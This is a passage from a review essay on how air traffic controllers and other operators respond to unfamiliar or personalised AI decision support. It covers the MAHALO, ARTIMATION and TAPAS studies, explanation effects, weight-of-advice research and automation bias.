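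| What had to match | Conflict 1 | Conflict 2 | Conflict 3 | Conflict 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which aircraft passed ahead of the other | 15 | 7 | 13 | 16 |
| Whether the first aircraft instructed went ahead or behind | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Whether the controller instructed one aircraft or both | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |

Westin concludes that controllers are consistent in their broad choices but not in the details, and that they often disagree with one another. The evidence for consistency is weaker than it looks, because three matches out of four is a low standard when there are only two possible outcomes. Random coin tosses would meet it in 10 cases out of 16, and the last two rows of the table are not far above that.

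The first row is well above it for three of the conflicts, but personal style may not be the reason. In Conflicts 1 and 4, more than 90% of all solutions sent the same aircraft ahead because the positions and speeds of the aircraft favoured that outcome.

Controllers varied a great deal in the details of their solutions. They produced between 19 and 32 different solutions to each conflict, counting which aircraft they instructed, whether they used a turn or a speed change, and in which direction. In Conflict 2, only one of the 16 controllers was consistent in all of these details, which the experiment used to define a controller's "own" solution. A replay could therefore match a solution the controller had once used but did not use habitually. This makes inconsistency a plausible explanation for many of the rejections. Checking whether the least consistent controllers also rejected the most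 replays would test this more directly.

The 14 Swedish participants gave similar results. Seven consistently sent the first aircraft they instructed behind the other, four consistently sent it ahead, and three did each twice. The group therefore had no single method that software could copy.

The participants' descriptions of their methods also didn't always match what they did. Seven had consistently solved the conflict so that aircraft A passed behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve it, none of them gave that answer, and four gave the opposite one. Software that relied on such descriptions could recommend solutions controllers don't use.

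### Distrust of machines, and the display

To test for a bias against machines, the researchers gave the five experienced controllers recommendations labelled as coming either from automation or from another controller. The solutions were the same under both labels. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations. The only one they rejected was a controller's own solution labelled as coming from automation.

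When the controllers compared the two sources directly in the questionnaires, they slightly favoured the human one. The largest difference, 19%, was on which source solved conflicts more like they would have. They also considered the automated source somewhat riskier and harder to work with. So the label affected their opinion of the advice, but there is no sign that it affected what they did with it.

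The controllers accepted almost every recommendation, however, so the test could hardly have detected a bias in their behaviour. It could not detect an effect of familiarity either, and the controllers accepted all ten of their colleagues' solutions. Two of the five said they had accepted recommendations they disagreed with. One participant explained, "Had no reason to distrust them." This was reasonable, since the researchers had told them that every recommendation was safe, but it means that acceptance reveals very little about what a controller thinks of the advice.

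The nine trainees used two versions of the display. The original ring showed safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other version used triangles to show the unsafe combinations of heading and speed, covering every speed the aircraft could fly. Trainees found the triangles more cluttered but said the triangles made it easier to see why the system had suggested a solution. They accepted the same number of recommendations with each version, 13 of 18.

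The trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own method (77.8%) and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's (66.7%). The difference is in the same direction as the result from Shannon, but it is only two recommendations and was not statistically significant. Westin and colleagues describe it as a replication, which seems too strong for a difference this small.

The display test raised another difficulty for software that tries to match its user. Trainees tended to use more speed changes with the triangles, which made those changes easier to judge. Their "own" solutions came from sessions with the original ring, so the advice may have matched a method they no longer preferred. A controller's method therefore depends partly on the tools available, and a recorded profile may be out of date once the display changes.

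Inconsistency has the most support of the three explanations. The other two remain possible because the source test had too few people and too few rejections to be conclusive, and both displays already gave controllers much information about the conflict.

### What the experiment says about unfamiliar advice

In the original experiment, both kinds of recommendation kept the aircraft apart, and the controllers knew that a colleague's solution would do so. They were still less likely to accept it, so safety alone cannot explain the difference.

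Controllers who rejected the advice did not necessarily make a mistake. A controller who rejected a colleague's turn and used another workable solution lost a few seconds and perhaps nothing else. Accepting all the advice would have been safe, but rejecting all of it could have been too, so these rejections are not clear cases of underreliance.

Two workable solutions may also differ in quality. Westin acknowledges that the positions of the aircraft in all four conflicts made some solutions better than others, for example by adding less distance. The way the contrasting advice was chosen may therefore have put the colleagues' solutions at a disadvantage. Suppose 12 of the 16 controllers solve a conflict one way and four solve it another way. When the advice repeats each controller's own solution, the popular method appears 12 times and the less popular one four times. When every controller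 receives the opposite solution, the popular method appears only four times and the less popular one 12 times. If the popular method is popular because it is better, the unfamiliar advice is worse on average.

The gap between 75.0% and 56.6% may have several causes. Some controllers may have rejected a solution because it differed from their own habit, others because few of their colleagues would have used it, and others because it sent an aircraft on a longer route. The experiment can't separate these reasons. It does show that controllers were less likely to accept a workable solution when it reflected someone else's way of working, at least when they were fairly inexperienced and had 15 seconds to decide.

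The study also leaves out the kind of advice that would make new software most worthwhile, which is a solution that looks odd at first but is clearly better than the controller's own, like some of the switching plans that grid software can find. Every recommendation came from one of the 16 controllers, so someone in the group had already thought of it. Testing the response to better but unfamiliar solutions would require advice with a measurable advantage, such as a shorter route or fewer later conflicts, and a record of whether controllers noticed that advantage. Westin, Borst and colleagues came closer in the later MAHALO project, described in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, which included machine-optimised advice. How likely surprising advice is to be right is a separate question.

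The experiment also did not include any wrong advice. A controller who accepts a recommendation more readily because it looks familiar may also be slower to notice when it is wrong. Westin warns that matching software to its user can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well the software performs. Controllers might then like software that suggests little they would not have thought of themselves.

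Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which software could begin with recommendations that match the controller's method and gradually introduce different ones as trust develops. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis. The consistency results suggest that even the first stage would be difficult, because the software would have to find a stable method to match.

### Seafarers who saw little reason to change

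A survey of seafarers appears at first to show the same reluctance to follow a machine. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) asked about a decision assistant for avoiding collisions between ships. About half of the 66 complete responses came from captains or officers of the watch. Participants looked at images of a developing encounter, described what they would do and then saw the assistant's recommendation, along with how much the rudder and the ship's speed had influenced it. One encounter was straightforward, while the other was more ambiguous, with several other vessels and a buoy nearby.

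Afterwards, participants rated the statement "After seeing the assistant, I changed what I intended to do" on a scale from 1 to 5. The median answer was 2 (somewhat disagree). Jirak and colleagues conclude that the assistant was unlikely to change participants' decisions.

But the seafarers had very little to change, because the assistant was always correct and most of them had already described the right action before they saw its recommendation. Open-minded and stubborn seafarers would have given the same answer. At Shannon, by contrast, the researchers made half of the advice differ from what the controller had done before.

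The survey has one advantage over the controller experiments, because participants wrote down their intended action before they saw the advice. The researchers could therefore compare each person's plan with the advice on the same occasion. The Shannon researchers compared the advice with a solution from several weeks earlier, which the controller might no longer have chosen. If researchers used the survey's method with advice that sometimes differed from the participant's plan, they could see who changed their mind and whether the change was an improvement.

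Participants' answers shifted slightly towards agreement with the statement in the ambiguous encounter, which Jirak and colleagues think may mean that seafarers are readier to consult an assistant when a situation is unclear. Trust scores hardly differed between the two encounters. The participants were looking at still images, with no ship to handle and no time pressure, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do on the bridge. In written comments, some were more worried that junior officers would depend on the assistant and never learn to judge traffic for themselves than that officers would ignore it.

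## What explanations change

The controllers at Shannon could see the advice but not the reason for it. An explanation might have made them more willing to accept a workable solution that they would not have chosen themselves. It might also have helped them tell good advice from bad. Greater acceptance does not always mean better decisions, because a persuasive explanation can lead controllers to accept a poor plan that they might have rejected if they had seen it clearly.

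### Matching the controller or explaining the advice

The European project MAHALO tested two remedies for advice that doesn't match how a controller solves conflicts. The software could learn to solve them as the controller does, or it could recommend the solution it calculates to be best and show the controller more of the basis for it. Before the trials, *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Nunes, Borst and colleagues, 2021) predicted that acceptance would rise with a closer match and with a more informative display.

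Westin and colleagues report that 34 controllers took part. After discarding faulty data from two, the researchers had 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022) lists 16 participants for Sweden, so both exclusions were probably in Sweden. In the project's guidelines, published in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) give the total as 35 in one place and 36 in another. The higher figure may include people who attended only the first phase. The Italians averaged 21.3 years of experience and the Swedes 16.5, compared with 2.5 years at Shannon.

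In the first phase, each controller solved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned to two of these conflicts, one between aircraft whose tracks met at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. This time, software handled the routine traffic and recommended a turn for one of the two aircraft. The advice was of three kinds:

- *Personal advice* followed the pattern in that controller's own earlier solutions.
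- *Group advice* came from a neural network that the researchers had trained on the solutions of many controllers.
- *Optimised advice* ignored the controllers' preferences and aimed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The advice also came with three levels of transparency. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. The second added a solution space diagram, which marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The third added text explaining the solution and stating how far apart the aircraft should pass. Each controller saw all nine combinations for both conflicts, or 18 runs in total. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its height. The Swedish controllers could also reject the advice and instruct the other aircraft.

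### How the controllers responded

The kind of advice made a difference, but not the same difference each time.

| Conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised advice above personal and group advice |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 nautical miles | No significant overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised advice above group advice |
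| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group advice above optimised advice |

The first row shows little about how the Italian controllers would treat unfamiliar advice, because the optimised advice evidently did not look unfamiliar to them. In that conflict, they generally accepted the optimised advice as it stood and adjusted the other two kinds. But they also rated it as more like their own solution than the advice that the researchers had modelled on them.

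The personal advice was the weak part of the experiment. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the advice on whatever patterns they could find in six attempts at each conflict. A few controllers were highly consistent, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. Advice labelled "personal" may therefore not have seemed familiar to the controller.

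The "optimised" advice also differed by country because the researchers gave the software different options. In Italy, 20 seconds into the scenario, it recommended a small turn of about 15 degrees. In Sweden, it waited more than a minute and a half and then aimed for a separation of over 10 nautical miles, twice the required minimum.

The distance between the aircraft mattered more than the label. Westin and colleagues split the controllers in each country into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the target in the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest display, the median change to the recommended separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the other. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 miles, and both groups brought the aircraft closer together than the software had advised. Reducing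 a planned separation of 10.5 miles by 3.24 still leaves more than 7, so these controllers may have been removing an unnecessary detour.

The groups were small, with nine controllers each in Italy and seven in Sweden. Seven measures, four conflicts and three displays allow 84 comparisons between the groups, of which about four would reach p < 0.05 by chance. Westin and colleagues report 11, and most of them point the same way, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison.

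### Why more information did not raise acceptance

Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. Contrary to the prediction, controllers tended to respond slightly less well to advice when they had more information about it. Westin and colleagues think the extra information made mismatches easier to see. For example, a controller might usually let aircraft pass 7 miles apart, while the software aims for 10.5. The turn looks reasonable as a line on the screen, but once the text gives the 10.5-mile figure, the controller can see that the turn is wider than necessary and reduce it.

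The Italian 68-degree conflict is a small example. When controllers saw only the line, those whose usual separation was farther from the software's target agreed with the optimised advice more than the others did. With the diagram and text, this group agreed less than the others, although this second difference was not statistically significant.

On this account, a display can work as intended and still lower acceptance. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the project's report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, gives the hypothetical example of software that works badly. Showing controllers how it reaches its advice ought to make them accept less of it. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim at understanding, so that controllers can decide whether the advice suits the situation.

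Controllers given unfamiliar advice most need to know why it is better than what they would have done, but the trials did not test that kind of explanation. The displays concentrated on the separation the advice aimed for and did not compare the advice with the controller's own solution. A controller who reads "10.5 miles" learns that the software is aiming for a wide margin, but not what the margin achieves. In their plans for the trials, Nunes and colleagues gave the example of a text explaining that one solution takes an aircraft less far off its route than another. Westin and colleagues still list as a next step explaining why the software's solution is better than the operator's. MAHALO therefore leaves open whether a good reason, rather than a fuller description, would persuade an experienced controller to change methods.

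### Does well-matched advice need explaining?

The project team summarized its ideas in a two-by-two grid, with the match between software and controller on one axis and transparency on the other. Cocchioni and colleagues give each combination a nickname.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor match** | "Stupid AI": does a strange thing, and the controller does not understand why | "Peculiar AI": does a strange thing, but the controller understands why |
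| **Close match** | "Confusing AI": does the right thing, but the controller does not understand why | "Perfect AI": does the right thing, and the controller understands why |

They conclude that the benefits were greatest when the advice matched the controller and the display explained little. In their view, software that does the right thing does not need to be transparent.

This is plausible as a claim about acceptance, because controllers who see their own method on the screen have little to work out, and a long explanation would delay them in a busy sector. But the results support it less firmly than its wording suggests. Italian controllers preferred the optimised advice in one conflict, and in the other the kind of advice made no overall difference to their agreement.

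A more basic problem is that the grid labels a close match "the right thing" and a poor match "a strange thing", although conformance does not measure quality. Software that copied a controller's mistakes could count as "perfect", while an excellent plan that nobody had thought of would count as "peculiar" at best.

MAHALO's seven measures could not reveal such cases. Five were of the controller's ratings or acceptance, and a sixth was response time. The seventh was the difference between the final separation and the recommended one, which shows how closely the controller followed the advice but not whether the result was better. If a controller habitually leaves 12 miles between aircraft, software that learned the habit would recommend long detours, and the controller would probably accept them quickly and rate them highly.

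Nunes and colleagues, who worked on the project, warned before the trials that copying a controller might mean copying poor actions. The guidelines recommend judging personalised software against performance targets as well. They also say that software should look for the best solution rather than merely mimic people, adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where reasonable, and explain any departure from them.

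That last guideline puts explanations where controllers are most likely to object. It helps less when a recommendation looks familiar but is wrong, for example because a storm blocks the usual turn, since the controller then has little reason to ask for an explanation. A display that always shows the surrounding traffic and the unsafe headings would give some protection, because the controller would not have to become suspicious first.

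Advice of any kind also adds to the controller's work because, as the CORDIS report notes, someone who previously had to find a solution now has to read the software's solution and compare it with their own. How the software frames the problem may also influence the answer. MAHALO's advice was always to turn one aircraft, which did not suit controllers who preferred to turn both slightly.

### When controllers want an explanation

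ARTIMATION, another European project, gave participants more to read than MAHALO did. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes a test with 21 people. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the participant description, the interview results and a joint paper with MAHALO all point to 11 experts and 10 students. The experts were seven instructors and four former controllers who had moved into research or training.

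Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic containing a conflict, studied a recommendation for up to a minute and then drew the solution they would use. The recommendations came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many possible sets of routes, then repeatedly selects mostly the best and alters and combines them. Participants saw its solutions in three forms:

- The *black box* showed the recommended routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
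- The *heat map* added coloured areas for the safe and conflicting routes that the algorithm had explored.
- The *storyboard* showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the limit of how long the controller could wait.

All 11 experts preferred the black box, as did six of the students. Three students chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The experts found the black box more straightforward and said it let them decide faster. Some participants worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar. Across the whole group, people reported understanding the advice better with the black box than with the storyboard, although the storyboard explained more. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

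The "black box" that the experts chose was more informative than its name suggests. It showed them where each aircraft would go and how close the aircraft would come to each other, which is much of what a controller needs to check a plan. The experts could do without an account of the other routes the algorithm had tried.

The experts and students also treated unfamiliar solutions differently. Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and start by assuming theirs was better. Students gave the two equal weight, and some said that a recommendation unlike their own made them doubt themselves. That doubt could have led students to drop either a poor plan or a good one. The study's performance scores were participants' own ratings, so they can't show which happened more often.

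Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, software development and reviews after the event, but not in decisions that controllers have to make quickly. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines the lessons of ARTIMATION and MAHALO, and similarly reserves transparency for tasks without tight time limits, such as planning.

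A third project, TAPAS, tested both kinds of work with Spanish operational staff, and it makes this rule look too simple. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report on simulations of conflict resolution in two sectors near Madrid and of flow management, where planners try to keep sectors from becoming overloaded the next day. Each simulation lasted three days, and the evidence comes from questionnaires, debriefings and observation.

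The controllers wanted little explanation, as expected. They asked for the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the predicted separation, the best solution and the point at which the aircraft should return to its planned route. The planners had far more time, but they also found that the software gave too much detail. It could show how its solution developed at each step of the calculation, and it used a decision tree to explain a particular flight's delay. The planners thought such detail might be useful for training and certification but said they would not consult it in daily work. They preferred to see a plan's effect on each sector, with figures for the delay saved and the number of flights affected, and to trace these to individual flights when necessary.

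The strategy was also unfamiliar to these planners, who normally dealt with one sector at a time. The software tried to relieve every overload at once by delaying flights or limiting their height. The planners did not reject this approach, but they had two concerns that an explanation of the calculation would not have addressed. They wanted an assurance that the software would not favour particular airlines or countries, and they objected to having to accept the whole package or none of it.

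Valle and colleagues conclude that seeing the impact of a proposed solution increases trust more than an explanation does. The planners' experience with their existing tools supports this. They already rely on CASA, an algorithm run by the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, to allocate delays. They cannot see how it works, but they trust it because it has kept solving the problem.

The TAPAS controllers still tended to accept solutions they would not have chosen, as long as these solved the conflict, whereas ARTIMATION's experts were reluctant. Time pressure may partly explain this, since conflicts in the TAPAS simulation often left little time to work out an alternative, while ARTIMATION's participants had up to a minute to study a single recommendation. But the two studies differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

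### Explanations and wrong advice

Studies of whether explanations improve decisions need to include wrong advice. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) included it in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, a study of cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but were not required to have worked as drone operators. Each reviewed 20 alerts from software that judged whether an attack had taken place. The researchers chose alerts so that the software was right on 14 and wrong on six. They included cases in which it was wrong but reported high confidence, so that its stated confidence would be a poor guide.

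A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third had a dashboard showing which data had influenced the verdict, what would have changed it, and how it responded when they altered the data themselves. The rest could ask questions of a language model, which summarised the results of the same analyses in ordinary sentences. Participants gave a judgement before and after using the display.

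| Measure (average) | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Correct reliance on the AI | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Correct self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The last two rows show relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the measures from the opening section. The first is how often participants switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong, and the second is how often they kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Participants kept their correct answer about 57% of the time when they saw only the AI's verdict, but only about 11% of the time with the conversation.

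Both explanations therefore helped people accept good corrections but made them worse at resisting bad ones. Accuracy still rose because the software was usually right. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 0.70 (14 out of 20), only slightly below the conversation group's 0.71 and the dashboard group's 0.74. If the software had been wrong about most of the alerts, the same readiness to agree would probably have lowered the scores.

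The difference would have been hard to predict from participants' ratings of the two explanations. They rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90) and reported almost identical trust (4.23 against 4.20). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent sentences made the advice easier to accept, while the dashboard's raw data encouraged people to look at the evidence. The self-reliance figures are based on few cases, since each participant saw only six wrong verdicts and the measure counts only those that the participant had first judged correctly.

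Experiments with simpler tasks have found even less benefit. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people recruited online to predict whether somebody earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Written explanations made participants more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy was no better than with the prediction alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the answer from that of the explanation. Participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw its explanation, although they ended up more confident.

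None of these people were judging a system they had run for years, and expert operators may be harder to mislead. In some TAPAS runs, the software was in charge of resolving conflicts and malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this from well-trained staff, and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the display helped.

A British study better illustrates how a display might help an expert find a fault. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. For any aircraft, the display highlighted the others that had influenced the program's decision. At one point Hawk, a rule-based program, treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a danger. The controllers saw that the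 gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They could diagnose the fault because the display showed which aircraft matter to each other, something they judge every day.

The other program, Falcon, plans for many aircraft together and showed its complete plans on the screen. The controllers valued this but found it "a lot to interpret". That could be a serious limitation, because software that plans for many aircraft together is also more likely to find solutions that people have missed.

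These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching the programs rather than controlling traffic themselves. Procter and colleagues found that the controllers judged the programs by their own standards of good controlling, and that a program could be transparent and safe and still fail to earn their trust. For example, Hawk kept giving an aircraft headings when the controllers would have let it resume its own navigation, which they called "over controlling". That criticism may well have been right, but a controller could object in the same words to an unfamiliar plan that was better than the usual one, and could not tell from a display of relevant aircraft whether the objection was correct.

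## How much weight unfamiliar advice deserves, and what happens when it is wrong

A controller who dislikes an unfamiliar plan usually has to decide whether to use it before anyone can tell if it is better than the familiar one. The weight the advice deserves depends on how often advice of that kind is right and how serious a mistake would be. For decades, psychologists have studied how much weight people actually give to advice, mostly by asking students to estimate numbers.

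### How far people move

The usual measure in this research is the weight of advice. A person gives an initial answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a controller plans to turn an aircraft by 10 degrees, the software recommends 30 degrees, and the controller settles on 15. The controller has moved 5 of the 20 degrees between the original plan and the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the controller kept the original plan, and a weight of 1 means the controller fully adopted the advice.

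*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* notes that the formula's ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial answer, and that values below 0 or above 1 are possible. If the software had recommended 11 degrees and the controller had moved from 10 to 12, the weight would be 2, although the plan had hardly changed.

Averages can also hide differences between people. In the pension experiment *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants gave the AI's investment advice a mean weight of 0.41. But 77 participants made no change, and the mean among those who revised their portfolios was 0.51.

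For many control room decisions, there is no middle option between the operator's plan and the advice. If an air traffic controller wants to turn an aircraft and the software recommends a climb, no instruction lies partway between the two. Where a compromise is possible, it may be dangerous. A grid operator who carries out half of a switching plan could load a line more heavily than if they had carried out all of it or none.

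When people choose between different strategies, researchers need to measure the weight they give advice with a switching rate, the share of cases in which people give up their first choice for the recommended one. This rate is most informative when calculated separately for right and wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports it for wrong advice. Participants made an identification, some then saw an AI recommendation that contradicted it, and the researchers counted how often people switched to a wrong answer. The rate was below 10% in both the US Military Academy sample and the general public sample.

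### Why people discount distant advice

*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) reports the classic experiments on distant advice. Thirty students estimated the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw another student's estimate for each event and could revise their own, with a small bonus for accuracy. The average weight of advice was only 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised. Even so, the revisions reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8.

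In another experiment with 48 participants, a computer selected advice that was near each person's initial estimate, far from it or in between. Yaniv also split the participants into two groups by how accurate their initial estimates were.

| Weight of advice | Near (24 years away on average) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
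| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more as it moved away from their own estimate, while the others showed no clear pattern. Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but cannot see the adviser's reasons. Those who know more can recall more reasons, so they hold their opinion more firmly. An experienced operator is in a similar position, with years of reasons for the usual method.

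The more knowledgeable group also had less to gain from advice. Advice reduced its average error by 6%, compared with 27% in the other group, so it was sensible for this group to discount the advice somewhat.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, challenged the idea that people simply give advice less weight the further it is from their initial estimate. Grouping distances into three broad categories could hide how people treat very close advice, so they varied the distance in small steps. People often ignored advice that almost matched their own answer. As the distance increased, the weight they gave the advice rose quickly and then slowly declined. One of the six experiments used historical dates, as Yaniv had, and produced the same curve.

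They also found that people moved their estimates further in absolute terms when the advice was further from their own. Yaniv's figures suggest the same. A weight of 0.33 on advice 24 years away means a move of about 8 years, while a weight of 0.17 on advice 94 years away means a move of about 16. Discounting extreme advice therefore gives only partial protection, because a small share of a large gap can still be large.

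Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own answers made them more confident, even when they did not change those answers. In a control room, software that happened to agree with an operator's mistaken plan could also make the operator more confident in it. The weight given to the advice would not show this, because it would be zero if the plan did not change.

People can also move towards advice they doubt. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants compared their own ranking with an AI's. When the two rankings were further apart, participants moved more towards the AI's (a correlation of 0.40) but judged it less correct (−0.23). Part of the first correlation is expected because someone who starts close to the advice has little room to move.

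People also give advice more weight when the adviser's description suggests higher quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (2023) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested a low-quality adviser, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested a high-quality one.

Expertise can make people too sceptical of software. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. But those professionals were making estimates, not operating a physical system in which one bad action can do lasting damage.

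Discounting advice that is far from one's own answer can still be rational. *Why do people give less weight to advice the further it is* (Ravazzolo and Røisland, 2010) shows mathematically that this can follow from knowing one's own competence better than the adviser's. A distant answer is then a sign that the adviser may not be very good.

### When scepticism is reasonable

The same reasoning applies to unfamiliar recommendations. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that software is right 95% of the time. When it is right, its advice is unfamiliar in 10% of cases, because good advice usually resembles what experienced people do. When it is wrong, the advice is unfamiliar in 60% of cases. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the operator would then see:

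| Recommendations | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Familiar | 855 | 20 | 98% |
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 30 | 76% |

An unfamiliar recommendation is therefore right with probability 95/125, or 0.76. An operator who trusts the software in general can still have good reason to hesitate over this particular advice.

Whether 0.76 is high enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that a right action gains one unit compared with the operator's own plan, and a wrong one loses ten. If *p* is the probability that the advice is right, accepting it pays off on average only if:

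*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10

This requires *p* to be greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. An operator who accepted all 125 unfamiliar recommendations would gain 95 units and lose 300, so rejecting them all would be better, even though three-quarters are right.

An independent check can make unfamiliar advice worth accepting. Suppose it passes 98% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones. Of the 125 unfamiliar recommendations, about 93 right ones and 3 wrong ones would pass. Each would then have a 0.97 probability of being right, which is above the threshold. Accepting only the recommendations that pass would gain about 93 units and lose 30. The operator would use nearly all the good unfamiliar advice, even if it still seemed strange.

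This result assumes, most importantly, that the check does not share the software's errors. If both use the same faulty forecast, for example, the check might pass 60% of the wrong recommendations instead of 10%. The probability would then rise only to 0.84, which is below the threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, the check has to stop at least 69% of wrong recommendations to bring the probability above the threshold. The result also assumes that the check works as well on unusual plans as on ordinary ones and leaves enough time to act.

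The example also assumes that the operator's own plan is adequate, so rejecting the advice loses only the potential gain. That may not be true in an emergency. If the operator's own plan would lose five units, accepting the advice is better whenever *p* exceeds 5/11, or about 0.45. An unfamiliar recommendation with a probability of 0.76 would then be worth accepting even without a check.

The threshold also depends on the harm an error would do. It is 0.5 if a wrong action loses as much as a right one gains, and 0.75 if a wrong action loses three times as much. An operator could therefore reasonably accept an unfamiliar switching action that is easy to reverse but refuse equally reliable advice to shut down a plant.

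Unfamiliarity is also weaker evidence of a mistake when the software is designed to find new strategies. If 40% of its right recommendations were unfamiliar, instead of 10%, then 380 of the 410 unfamiliar recommendations would be right. That probability, 0.93, is high enough to accept them without a check. A grid tool that searches thousands of untried topologies may be closer to this case than software that copies common practice. Operators in a real control room don't know these percentages at the start and have to estimate them from tests and past results. The calculation also treats every recommendation as either right or wrong, although many plans are better in some respects and worse in others.

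### Automation bias

The calculation assumes that the operator weighs the advice at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

The concept comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits by the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises their distinction between errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert. Even experienced pilots made both kinds of error when previously reliable automation gave them wrong guidance.

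Unfamiliar advice may still cause errors of commission, even though its strangeness attracts attention, because checking a strange plan takes more work than checking an ordinary one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

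The strength of automation bias in experts is less clear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other experiments had no incentive to review the advice properly.

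Working operators do have that incentive, but they may not have the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as mixed. The effect may depend on the task.

### Unfamiliar doses in intensive care

Some of the most useful evidence on experts comes from intensive care, where researchers have tested how doctors respond to advice that differs from normal practice. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The best doses for an individual patient are unknown, and doctors differ widely in what they prescribe.

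A system called the AI Clinician used reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 patients in the United States to recommend these doses. For each four-hour period, it assigned the patient to one of 750 states and suggested a dose of each drug. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* summarises the original study as finding that the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Survival was highest among patients whose actual doses had been closest to its advice. This association in old records does not prove that following the advice would have saved more patients.

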